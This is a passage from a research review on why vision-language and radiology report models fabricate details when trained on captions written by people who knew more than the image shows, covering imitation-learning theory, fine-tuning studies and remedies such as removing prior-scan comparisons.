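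"Perhaps the mother" and "woman" both avoid false statements, but the hedged caption is more informative because it includes the most likely relationship.

Real photographs usually contain cues that change the odds, such as age, clothing and posture. If these cues let the model identify a subset in which 95% of the women were mothers, its error rate there would be 5% if it always chose the likeliest word and 9.5% if it sampled. Better cues reduce the errors, but the model's captions still don't express the remaining uncertainty.

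### Imitating someone who knows more

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents met this problem earlier, because they often have an agent imitate an expert that has more information than the agent does. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove that an agent that imitates such an expert as closely as possible learns the expert's average behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the agent. The proof assumes that the agent can represent any behaviour based on what it sees, and that training finds the optimum.

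One of their examples shows why averaging can be so harmful. An agent faces four doors. One needs a code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change each time. The teacher knows where the best door is and always opens it. A student who imitates the teacher without that knowledge learns to open one of the three uncoded doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3. It could have received 1 every time by learning the code, but the teacher never uses the coded door, so imitation never teaches the student to use it. In captioning, "a woman" is a similarly safe choice that a well-informed writer has little reason to make.

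*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) applies the argument to language models. Sampling from the averaged distribution is mathematically the same as guessing the hidden information and then writing as though the guess were an observation. Gao points out that this failure is hard to notice because nothing in the output marks the guess. Asking questions doesn't solve the problem, because a model that imitates people asks for information as often as they do, which is too seldom if it knows less. By the same reasoning, a model trained on hedged captions learns to hedge where the writers were unsure, which may not be where the model lacks information.

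The information also doesn't have to be missing from the input. In Gao's example, a model is worse at mental arithmetic than its human demonstrator and so uses a calculator too rarely. The time on the wristwatch is a similar case.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, examine what happens after the guess. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that each box is the right one half the time, and that whoever opens a box finds the prize. When the model has to choose without seeing where the prize is, it picks a box at random, which is reasonable, but then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. The expert's choice was strong evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew, but the model chose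 without knowing, so the correct prediction is still one half.

The model's mistake is to treat its own action as an observation. In the notation of causal inference, it uses $P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1$ when it should use $P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The $do$ means that the model itself chose $a$, so the hidden information did not influence the choice.

The same thing can happen within a caption. Suppose the model samples "aunt" for a new park photograph. The probability that the woman is the aunt is still 20%, because the model was guessing. But in training, "aunt" came only from writers who knew the relationship, and the model bases the rest of the caption on the words so far. It is therefore likely to continue as if the guess were correct, mentioning "her sister's son" later in the caption and answering "no" if a user asks whether the woman is the mother.

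Ortega and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a gambling problem with five options, using a noisy expert who picked the best option 60% of the time. They show three runs of 20 rounds in which the model treated its own past choices as evidence. In two of them, it mostly repeated an inferior option. When it treated its choices as interventions, it moved towards the best option in all three runs.

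They expect the effect to be small when observations reveal most of the hidden information. In captions, it should therefore be small for the colour of a coat in plain view and much larger for family relationships. They also warn that a model trained on its own output will confirm its delusions, which is a concern for developers who use models to write training captions.

Their remedy is to have the expert respond to the model's choices during training, but the writers of a finished caption dataset are no longer available to do this. Ortega and colleagues called learning from fixed recordings an open problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden factors that the expert can see from those that nobody sees, and infers the expert's information from the history of what happened. This works in simulated control tasks, but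 a single photograph has no such history.

There is also direct evidence that well-informed writers express less uncertainty. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a language model solve mathematics problems with and without being given the solution. When the solution was provided, ten marker words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "wait" fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8. The responses were also much shorter, but the markers still fell from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

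Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written without the solution and, separately, on 800 written with it. The first set barely changed the model's score on the MATH500 test, from 92.2 to 90.9, but the second cut it to 65.5. Both sets contained only correct answers, so false statements can't explain the difference. However, the sets differed in length as well as hedging, and the test measured reasoning rather than description.

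### Do trained models really make blind guesses?

The probability argument describes an ideal model. A real one might memorise its training examples instead, or produce something arbitrary when it lacks information. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this on text. They propose that during fine-tuning, a model learns a single default for all the questions it can't answer, which they call a "blind guess". It is the distribution of answers $G$ with the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

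$$G = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} \ell(P, s_i)$$

$U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, meaning those that need knowledge the pretrained model lacks. The training target for example $i$ is $s_i$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The guess is blind because it must use the same distribution for every question. In supervised fine-tuning, that distribution equals the mix of answers across the unfamiliar examples. For the park photographs, it would be 80% "mother" and 20% "aunt".

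To test this, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four answer choices, A to D. In one version of the data, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, this was true only of familiar questions, and the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first version moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, while the other moved towards an even split between B and C. Lower accuracy alone wouldn't make a model avoid A and D, so this is strong evidence that the unfamiliar training examples determine how a model answers when a question is unfamiliar.

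They ran a similar test with TriviaQA, which asks for short written answers. A model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the researchers relabelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that response to unfamiliar test questions, while still answering most familiar ones correctly.

A control model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but their placement didn't depend on familiarity, and neither did the model's responses. For captions, this suggests that adding hedges at random would achieve little, and that developers have to attach them to details the model can't determine.

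Kang, Wallace and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, where the scoring rule determines how a model responds by default. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when doing so lost none. A random guess on a four-choice question loses 1.75 points on average, which is better than losing 3 but worse than losing none. Training after the caption stage can therefore weaken or strengthen a habit learned from captions.

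Their long-form experiments are closer to dense captions. They trained models to write biographies and plot summaries, then checked each claim. After ordinary fine-tuning, 47% of the claims in the biographies and 45% of those in the plot summaries were true. Reinforcement learning with a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar claims raised these to 64% and 80%. The ordinary model described the little-known puppet series *Sam and Friends* as being about a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with reinforcement learning described it as a series of short films featuring puppets. That answer is less detailed and closer to the truth, although the researchers mark "short films" as false.

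Kang, Wallace and colleagues say their account doesn't yet explain partial familiarity, which is the main difference between their experiments and captioning. In the park photographs, the model can recognise the woman, the infant and the lawn, and only the relationship between the woman and the infant is hidden. The probability argument applies to each word separately, but the researchers classified whole questions as familiar or unfamiliar.

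### Facts that are new to the model

A model that sees the same captions often enough can also memorise them, including parts it cannot infer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how such memorisation affects a text model's other answers, using PaLM 2-S and factual questions such as where a place is or who founded something. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 17 answers to each of ten different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

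The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when performance on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen. The researchers describe the relationship with a linear equation:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

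$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half should lower the score by about 4 points. The observed score fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Training on unknown facts made the model less accurate even on facts it had known well. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the easiest questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on types of question that weren't in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns a general behaviour of giving answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

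Relabelling the unknown half as "I don't know" helped here too, removing more than half of the wrong answers, but it also removed some of the right ones. At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% without the relabelling.

Early stopping may offer less protection than these results suggest. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented biographies to control exactly which facts a model had already seen. They worked mainly with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and repeated key tests on other models with up to 32 billion parameters. Training for their standard three passes on unknown facts of one type, such as people's university subjects, cut accuracy on known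 facts of that type by more than half.

They also found that a few unknown facts did much more harm when the model saw no known facts of the same type. If this carries over to images, details that a model can almost never determine from a picture, such as family relationships, should do more harm than colours, which it can usually see.

The comparison with captions is imperfect because a fact about a town can come up again in a new question, while memorising that the woman in one photograph is an aunt doesn't help with the next photograph. A model can also learn in a single pass through the data that "mother" is common in such captions, but it usually needs repetition to memorise individual cases. When a model trains on a large caption dataset for only one or a few passes, the details it fabricates are therefore more likely to come from blind guesses than from memorisation. Memorisation matters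 more when developers fine-tune repeatedly on a small set.

### Tests with images

Before the text experiments, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar default in networks trained mostly on images. As pictures became less like the training data, for example through added noise, the networks' predictions usually drifted towards the best answer possible without the input. For a classifier, that answer is the overall mix of labels in the training data. Adversarial images were one exception. The finding shows that such defaults also occur outside text, but it concerns unusual pictures rather than ordinary ones with one detail that can't be determined.

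In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on detailed descriptions written by the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. On POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in an image, LLaVA's score fell below its original 85.9 and kept falling as the number of descriptions rose from 2,500 to 10,000. The model also fabricated more in its own descriptions. Chen and colleagues conclude that it learned to guess at details it couldn't make out. Yanuka and colleagues had proposed the same explanation for dense captions in 2024.

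The result fits the mechanism, but the experiment had no comparison group trained on simpler descriptions of the same images. The stronger model's mistakes or the change in style could explain part of the decline.

Another of their tests suggests that some fabrication has a cause outside the mechanism, which is that the model fails to use what it can see. They took the objects that LLaVA-1.5 had fabricated in its captions, asked the same model whether each was in the image, and deleted those for which it answered "no". The share of captions with a fabricated object fell from 49% to 36%. An ideal model would already have used that information when it wrote the caption. The test may overstate how much fabrication has this cause, because it asked only about absent objects, and a model that generally tends to answer "no" would also do well.

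The closest image counterpart to the "I don't know" experiments comes from Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected questions about clear images that require factual knowledge, and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B each one ten times. If it was right less than 70% of the time, they counted the answer as unknown and made "I don't know" the target. On a test set with 40% unknown questions, the results after supervised fine-tuning were:

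| Share of all test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 45.8% | 34.4% |
| "I don't know" to an unknown question | 1.8% | 32.7% |
| Neither | 52.4% | 32.9% |

The relabelling changed the model's behaviour on images much as it had on text, and the model again gave fewer correct answers. Preference training, which also showed the model which of two responses was better, changed its behaviour less. One version kept correct answers at 45.9% and raised appropriate admissions of ignorance to 14.1%. However, Song and colleagues targeted gaps in the model's factual knowledge rather than details missing from the image. Their questions are also separate, so a model can decline one without deciding what to leave out of a longer description.

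### What the mechanism predicts

If this account is right, changing the captions should have specific effects:

- Deleting false captions should do little for details the image never settles, as long as true but unsupported ones remain. Deleting the unsupported details should reduce fabrication, even though many of them are true.
- A model that samples should state a hidden detail about as often as writers do for similar images. A model that picks the likeliest word should change abruptly when a safer wording becomes the most common one.
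- Hedges should help if they mark what the model can't determine. The same number of hedges placed at random should produce hedges at random.
- Sharper vision should reduce errors about the time on a watch, but not about who is whose mother. Giving the model the writer's source, both in training and in use, should make relationships and names more accurate.
- The same detailed captions should do more harm to a model with weaker vision.
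- After a model has written an unsupported detail, the rest of its caption should agree with that detail more often than the image justifies.

The prediction about vision is especially useful because an explanation based on a general lack of visual ability would predict improvement in both cases. The account would be doubtful if fabrication stayed the same after a large change in the captions, or if models mostly fabricated things that writers rarely mention for such images.

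Experimenters also need to hold other influences constant, such as caption length and later training. Cutting unsupported details makes captions shorter, and a model that learns to write shorter captions has fewer chances to fabricate. Later training can also interfere, particularly if its scoring rewards a lucky guess over admitting ignorance.

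## What happens when the writer knew things the image does not show?

Chest X-ray reports are the clearest case of a writer knowing more than the image shows. Radiologists usually compare a new scan with earlier ones, so their reports contain phrases such as "unchanged from prior". These statements are normally true and help the doctor who ordered the scan, but many models train on one scan at a time, paired with its report. A single X-ray can show fluid around the lungs, but not whether there was less of it last week.

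Most of the research uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images with their reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the reports for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "stable" and "again", and found at least one in 76.3% of them. Radiologists clearly do commonly make comparisons, though this figure somewhat overestimates how often, because "degenerative changes in the spine" also matches.

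Models trained on radiology reports that compare an image with an earlier one learn to write "stable" even when they have no earlier image. An invented "stable" could delay treatment, and it can also replace useful information. For example, a reader who lacks the earlier report can't learn from "Cardiac size is unchanged" whether the heart is enlarged.

### Deleting the comparisons

The most direct experiment is in *Bidirectional Captioning for Clinically Accurate and Interpretable Models* (Quigley, Cha and colleagues, 2023). They trained RadTex, a model that writes a report from a single X-ray, on reports with and without references to earlier scans. They removed the references with a pattern-matcher that deleted every sentence containing "prior" or "compar", which also catches "compared" and "comparison".

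| | Reports citing earlier scans | Clinical accuracy (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reports | 52.5% | – |
| RadTex, references kept | 43.0% | 0.254 |
| RadTex, references deleted | 0.1% | 0.242 |

The share of reports citing an earlier scan fell by 99.8%. The researchers measured clinical accuracy with CheXpert, a program that identifies which of 14 labels, mostly medical conditions, apply to a report. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model finds, and macro-F1 is the average F1 across the labels. Macro-F1 fell by 0.012, or about one point out of 100. This is 4.7% of the original score, so a loss given as 4% or 5% is relative.

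Part of this decline may come from deleting whole sentences. For example, one MIMIC-CXR sentence says both that an opacity has increased since the earlier scan and that it suggests pneumonia. Deleting the sentence removes the mention of possible pneumonia along with the comparison. The part of RadTex that processes images did not get worse. On a separate test of recognising nine conditions, it scored 79.3 with references to earlier scans deleted and 78.7 with them kept, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

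These results fit the probability argument well. RadTex cited earlier scans nearly as often as radiologists did. It nearly stopped when its training data no longer contained such citations, although most of those in the original data were presumably true.

But the 99.8% probably overstates how much of the habit disappeared. Quigley and colleagues scored the output by looking for the same kind of keywords they had used to filter the training reports, so the model could learn comparisons that the filter missed and the scoring would also miss. The final RadTex model trained on the filtered reports, and its published examples include several comparisons that don't contain "prior" or "compar": the outline of the heart is "stable", fluid in the lungs "has worsened", tubes are "unchanged in position", and a catheter "has been removed".

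The gap could be large. The narrow pattern matched 52.5% of radiologists' reports and the 18 keywords matched 76.3%, though the two figures cover different sets of reports. A longer list doesn't fully solve the problem, because keywords can miss a change in the position of a tube, as Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*. On 1,975 sentences, a language model identified comparisons with an F1 of 94.0%, against 82.7% for the best earlier method. Running a checker like this on the output of both versions of RadTex would give a better estimate of how much the deletion reduced the habit.

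### Rewriting and trimming

Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove the comparisons while keeping the rest of each sentence. They edited 103 reports by hand as examples and tested two automatic methods. In one, a classifier called FilBERT flagged sentences that referred to an earlier scan, and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the other, a small medical language model labelled each word "keep" or "remove".

Trimming scored an F1 of 0.84 and rewriting scored 0.56, based on how closely the words each method removed matched those a person removed. This measure favours trimming. For example, GPT-3 rewrote "Again seen are heterogeneous opacities" as "Heterogeneous opacities" and lost credit for dropping "seen are", although its version reads better than the human edit, "Seen are heterogeneous opacities". GPT-3 also made real mistakes, such as leaving "slightly more confluent" in place. Trimming sometimes left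 fragments, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours.", which has no verb.

Some sentences can't be repaired from the text alone. For example, "Heart size is stable" has to become a statement about the heart's current size, which the sentence doesn't give. A radiologist and two medical students therefore removed or rewrote the comparisons in the test set by hand.

Ramesh and colleagues chose trimming, which was also cheaper, and applied it to the whole collection. The number of keywords signalling a comparison fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. They then retrained a system that takes an X-ray and retrieves the existing report or sentences that match it best, instead of writing its own. They called the new version CXR-ReDonE.

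CXR-ReDonE came closer to the hand-edited test reports on all three measures. The best BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351. The 2.57% that the paper reports as an absolute improvement is the relative gain, and the absolute gain is 0.0059. These scores don't show how often the system still cited an earlier scan. A retrieval system can output only what is in its collection, so cleaning that collection removes comparisons from the output whatever the model has learned. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than RadTex about how training creates the habit.

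### Penalising the comparisons

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, started with a model that had already learned the habit. They had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 reports, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". They then used each original and its edited version as a pair. Let $\Delta(y)$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of report $y$ compared with the starting model. The loss is

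$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the edited report, $y_l$ the original, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant. Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the target text more likely. This loss also falls when the model becomes less likely to write the original. In two of the three versions, the researchers gave less weight to lines that were the same in both reports, or ignored them.

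| Training | Lines citing earlier scans, per report | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
| Preference training, equal weights | 0.42 | 64% |
| Preference training, shared lines at half weight | 0.28 | 85% |
| Preference training, shared lines ignored | 0.39 | 70% |

The error rates come from radiologists who read only 33 reports per model, so a difference of a few points means little. The rise from 64% to 85% amounts to about seven reports, which is enough to be a concern.

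Fine-tuning on edited reports barely helped, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't remove the habit. But their figures suggest the model may have learned the rate of comparisons in its training data, as RadTex did. When editing the reports, GPT-4 missed about 40% of the comparisons, leaving 23,169 lines with a comparison in 19,806 training reports, or about 1.2 per report. The fine-tuned model produced 1.28 per report. The result shows that partial cleaning can fail, but the study didn't test thorough cleaning.

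This study used a broader measure than RadTex's, based on 43 word fragments. The automatic count of comparison lines matched the radiologists' count in 135 of 165 reports. When the counts differed, the automatic one was usually too high.

### Supplying the missing context

Removing comparisons leaves a model less able to make them when an earlier scan is available. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, instead gave the model what the radiologist had: other views from the same examination, the reason for the scan, the technique, and earlier studies with their reports. They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, with and without this context, then tested both versions without it. They counted the reports containing any of 33 expressions such as "stable", "new" or "compared to".

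| Part of the report | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings (detailed observations) | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression (summary and diagnosis) | 43.8% | 25.8% |

Comparisons without a source fell by about half in the findings and two-fifths in the impressions, even though the training reports kept all their comparisons. This is probably because the model could now learn when radiologists make comparisons. If reports with no earlier study attached contain fewer comparisons, a model whose input shows whether a study is attached will write fewer when there is none.

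A quarter of the impressions still contained one of the listed expressions. Some are probably harmless, since the list includes words like "recent" and "developing". But the context in training was also incomplete. The model received at most two earlier studies, and one training report describes air around the lung as "new from prior exam" although the dataset has no earlier study for that patient. Examples like this still teach the model to refer to exams it has not seen.

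Context also made the reports more accurate, but only when the model had it both in training and in use. With context in both, a score for clinical content on the main test set for impressions rose from 52.7 to 57.1. The score was 52.6 when the model had context only in use, and 51.6 when it had context only in training. The earlier studies accounted for little of the gain, raising the score from 55.9 to 57.1 when added to all the other context.

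A model can have an earlier scan and still compare it badly with the new one. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) tested models that received both the earlier scan and its report. GPT-5, GPT-4o and MedGemma barely outscored a baseline that copied the earlier report word for word. The paper's own model, UniRG-CXR, was trained with reinforcement learning to use the earlier material, and it did better. Having the earlier scan and report gives a model a legitimate basis for writing "unchanged", but developers still have to check that the model uses them. They can't use the count by Kang, Lee and colleagues for this, because it covers only reports written without context.

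### Suppressing comparisons inside the model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, left both the training data and the model's weights alone. They fed a trained model pairs of reports on the same X-ray, one with comparisons and one without, and recorded how its internal activations differed. After sorting the differences by type of comparison, such as "worsened" or "unchanged", they combined them into a single direction $v$ that was meant to represent comparison in general. While the model writes, they shift its activations $h$ away from that direction:

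$$\tilde{h} = \lVert h \rVert \cdot \text{norm}\!\left(\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} + \lambda v\right), \qquad \lambda < 0$$

Here "norm" scales a vector to length 1, so the shift changes the activations' direction but not their size. A hospital could switch the method off whenever an earlier scan is available, which it can't do with a model retrained on cleaned reports.

The results depend on the model and the measure. For each case, the table gives the setting where the main method has the lowest classifier score. The classifier, FilBERT, estimates how likely a text is to cite an earlier scan. The last column gives the share of words that belong to a list of comparison phrases.

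| Model and test set | Classifier score | Comparison words |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedGPT, MIMIC-CXR | 0.237 → 0.189 | 0.81% → 0.79% |
| BiomedGPT, CheXpert Plus | 0.223 → 0.153 | 15.8% → 17.2% |
| BiomedGPT, IU-Xray | 0.198 → 0.124 | 16.6% → 12.0% |
| Small encoder-decoder model, MIMIC-CXR | 0.270 → 0.289 | 1.11% → 1.12% |
| LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | 0.051 → 0.051 | 0% → 0% |

Both measures improved clearly only for IU-Xray. For BiomedGPT on MIMIC-CXR, the classifier score fell but the share of comparison words barely changed. The word count may be unreliable, since the paper gives a score of zero to a report that contains both "increased" and "stable", two words on its list. The classifier isn't fully independent either, because Ramesh and colleagues, who built it, also produced the cleaned reports that Li and colleagues used to find the direction $v$. The classifier may therefore miss the same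 things the cleaning missed.

Li and colleagues attribute the lack of effect on LLaVA-Med to its architecture, which takes in the image only at the start. But LLaVA-Med already made almost no comparisons, so there was hardly anything to suppress.

On MIMIC-CXR, BiomedGPT's clinical accuracy rose from 0.224 to 0.321 on the CheXpert score, a much larger change than the fall in comparisons. The examples suggest that the method does more than remove comparisons. One original report describes fluid around both lungs, an enlarged heart and the wires of a pacemaker. The steered version has one line about mild fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. This is closer to the radiologist's short summary but leaves out the heart and the pacemaker, so part of the improvement may come from writing less.

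### Choosing a remedy

The studies count comparisons in different ways, so their percentages don't rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Best evidence that it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete sentences | Quigley and colleagues: citations nearly vanish, by a narrow measure | Current findings disappear with them |
| Rewrite or trim | Ramesh and colleagues: 68% fewer keywords in the training reports | Leaves fragments and many comparisons |
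| Penalise | Banerjee and colleagues: about 70% to 80% fewer lines with comparisons | The strongest version made more major errors |
| Supply the source | Kang, Lee and colleagues: about 40% to 50% fewer reports with comparisons when the source is absent | Needs complete records |
| Suppress in use | Li and colleagues: lower classifier scores on one model | Failed on another model and may shorten reports |

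For a system that will only receive one scan, thorough rewriting is the best option in principle because it keeps the current findings. It requires a language model that edits better than GPT-3 or GPT-4 did in these experiments, and Wang, Figueredo and colleagues' results suggest that newer models can at least reliably find the sentences that need rewriting. Supplying earlier scans makes more sense for a system that will sometimes have them. Developers could also combine the two approaches by keeping a comparison when the training example includes the earlier scan and rewriting it when it doesn't, but none of these studies tested that.

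### Beyond X-rays

The problem is unusually easy to fix in radiology, because radiologists use a fairly small vocabulary for comparisons and hospitals often keep the earlier scan. It is harder to fix in photo captions, because there is usually no record of which writers knew that the woman was the mother, or how they knew.

Film audio description is an intermediate case. A describer has watched the whole film and knows the characters' names, and often what happens next. If a developer cuts the film into short clips and trains a model on each clip with its description, the model has to produce "Anna opens the letter" from a few seconds of a woman at a table. It may recognise an actor from another training clip, but it can only guess a character's name in a new film. The developer can use the same remedies here, either replacing each name with "someone", which discards information that listeners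 want, or giving the model a cast list with photographs, much as news captioning systems receive the article. This argument is based on how the training works, not on a measured rate of invented names.

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) measured unsupported replies in three datasets of conversations, in which people chatted about a topic after receiving a short text about it. Two linguists judged 200 replies from each dataset and 200 from each of three models trained on it. They counted a reply as unsupported if any part of it went beyond the text, even if it was true.

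| Share of replies with unsupported content | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Much of what people added was opinion, feeling or personal experience. This is natural in conversation, where speakers can draw on their own lives, but a model that learns to write "I loved that film as a child" has no such experience to draw on. People also added facts about the topic that weren't in the text, which is closer to a radiologist using an earlier scan.

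Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the habit. With samples of 200, differences of less than about nine points could easily be chance, so the evidence is good for GPT-2 on all three datasets and for DoHA on TopicalChat, but not for the other increases. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Crowdworkers who judged 4,000 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia found unsupported content in 74.4% of them. That would leave GPT-2 only seven points higher, though the two groups of judges may have applied different standards.

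An ideal model that samples would match the human rate, so something else must cause the excess. One candidate is how the models choose words. All three sampled only from the most likely words, which can make a common habit more common, as lowering the temperature does in the park example. Dziri and colleagues suggest this and other causes, such as errors that build on earlier errors, but test none of them. Amplification is not inevitable, since RadTex also sampled from the more likely words and cited earlier scans slightly less often than radiologists did.

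CTRL was trained on replies labeled for properties such as whether the text supported them, so its developers could ask for supported replies. On Wizard of Wikipedia, this cut unsupported content to well below the rate in human replies. But the linguists judged 42% of CTRL's replies there uncooperative, mostly because the model copied large pieces of the text without responding to what the other speaker said.

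## What happens when captions describe details the model cannot make out?

Some details, such as the time on the wristwatch, are in the image but too fine for the model to extract. Developers can only improve the model's vision or change the captions, because there is no missing input to supply, unlike when a radiologist relied on an earlier scan that the hospital can give the model. Most of the experiments so far have changed the captions.

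Min and colleagues ran the clearest recent test. They fine-tuned two small open models on 9,647 human captions from DOCCI, whose annotators wrote and refined each description in stages, then scored the models' captions of 400 images from ImageInWords.

| Model | Further training | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | None | 64.1 | 54.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Human captions | 58.2 | 56.5 |
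| InternVL3.5-4B | ReflectCAP captions | 66.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Human captions | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ReflectCAP captions | 69.9 | 63.5 |

After the models were trained on the human captions, a larger share of what they wrote was false, and their captions conveyed hardly any more of the image. The training adjusted only the language model, so it could teach the models to write like DOCCI's annotators but not to make out the details the annotators saw.

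The ReflectCAP captions describe the same DOCCI images, but the procedure behind them takes a model's limits into account. The model first captions 30 images that already have human captions. It compares each of its captions with the image and the human caption, and lists what it invented and what it missed. It condenses these lists into at most five rules about what to avoid, such as not inferring colours that are ambiguous, and at most five about what to include. For each new image, it writes two captions, one under each set of rules. It then adds details from the second caption to the first if it can confirm them in the image. In the main experiments, the model whose captions need improving does all of this itself.

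Min and colleagues conclude that the human captions described details the models could not perceive. The comparison is strong because both sets of captions describe the same images, but the sets also differ in style and wording. ReflectCAP also had the advantage that its rules came from human captions in ImageInWords, the collection that supplied the test images, so the rules may partly reflect what those annotators like to mention. This can't explain the whole benefit, because the rules also helped on two other benchmarks when the researchers used them as prompts.

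Qwen2.5-VL-7B's factuality fell to 57.0 after one pass through the human captions and barely changed over the next two. In Gekhman and colleagues' text experiments, by contrast, unfamiliar facts did most of their harm after many passes, once the model had memorised them. An immediate drop fits better with the model guessing at details that it cannot see, such as the counts, materials and exact positions that these captions usually give.

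Another experiment helps to rule out fine-tuning itself as the cause. Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on descriptions from the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained another copy on 10,000 of LLaVA's own descriptions. On the AMBER benchmark, training on Qwen's descriptions raised the share of responses with fabricated content from 31.2% to 62.7%, while training on LLaVA's own left it almost unchanged at 30.6%. Qwen3-VL recognises objects better than LLaVA, so the descriptions that increased fabrication were probably the more accurate ones.

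### Three examples in a prompt

Human captions can have a similar effect without any training. When Min and colleagues put three randomly chosen human captions into the prompt as examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's factuality fell from 68.3 to 49.9, a larger drop than fine-tuning on thousands of captions had caused. GPT-4.1-mini's factuality fell only from 83.6 to 81.9, and its coverage rose from 68.1 to 71.5.

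Part of the fall in small models' scores may simply be because long prompts confuse them. On a sample of 100 images, InternVL3.5-4B scored 66.6 for factuality when it applied the two sets of ReflectCAP rules in separate steps, but 55.8 when a single prompt contained both. The rules included explicit warnings against fabrication, so a long prompt can itself lower factuality. This explanation doesn't apply to the fine-tuning result.

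The same request for detail can lead a model to add a correct detail for one image and a false one for another. Under one ReflectCAP rule, Qwen3-VL-8B had to confirm the exact placement of objects. For a photograph of a restaurant table, the model correctly added that a fork and knife lay beside a dish. For a farm photograph, it falsely added that a chicken stood slightly higher than a goat's head.

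### Editing captions to fit the model

If training on details the model cannot make out causes it to fabricate, removing those details from the captions should reduce fabrication. Yanuka and colleagues built KnowAda to remove them, using Google's Gemini models for the language tasks.

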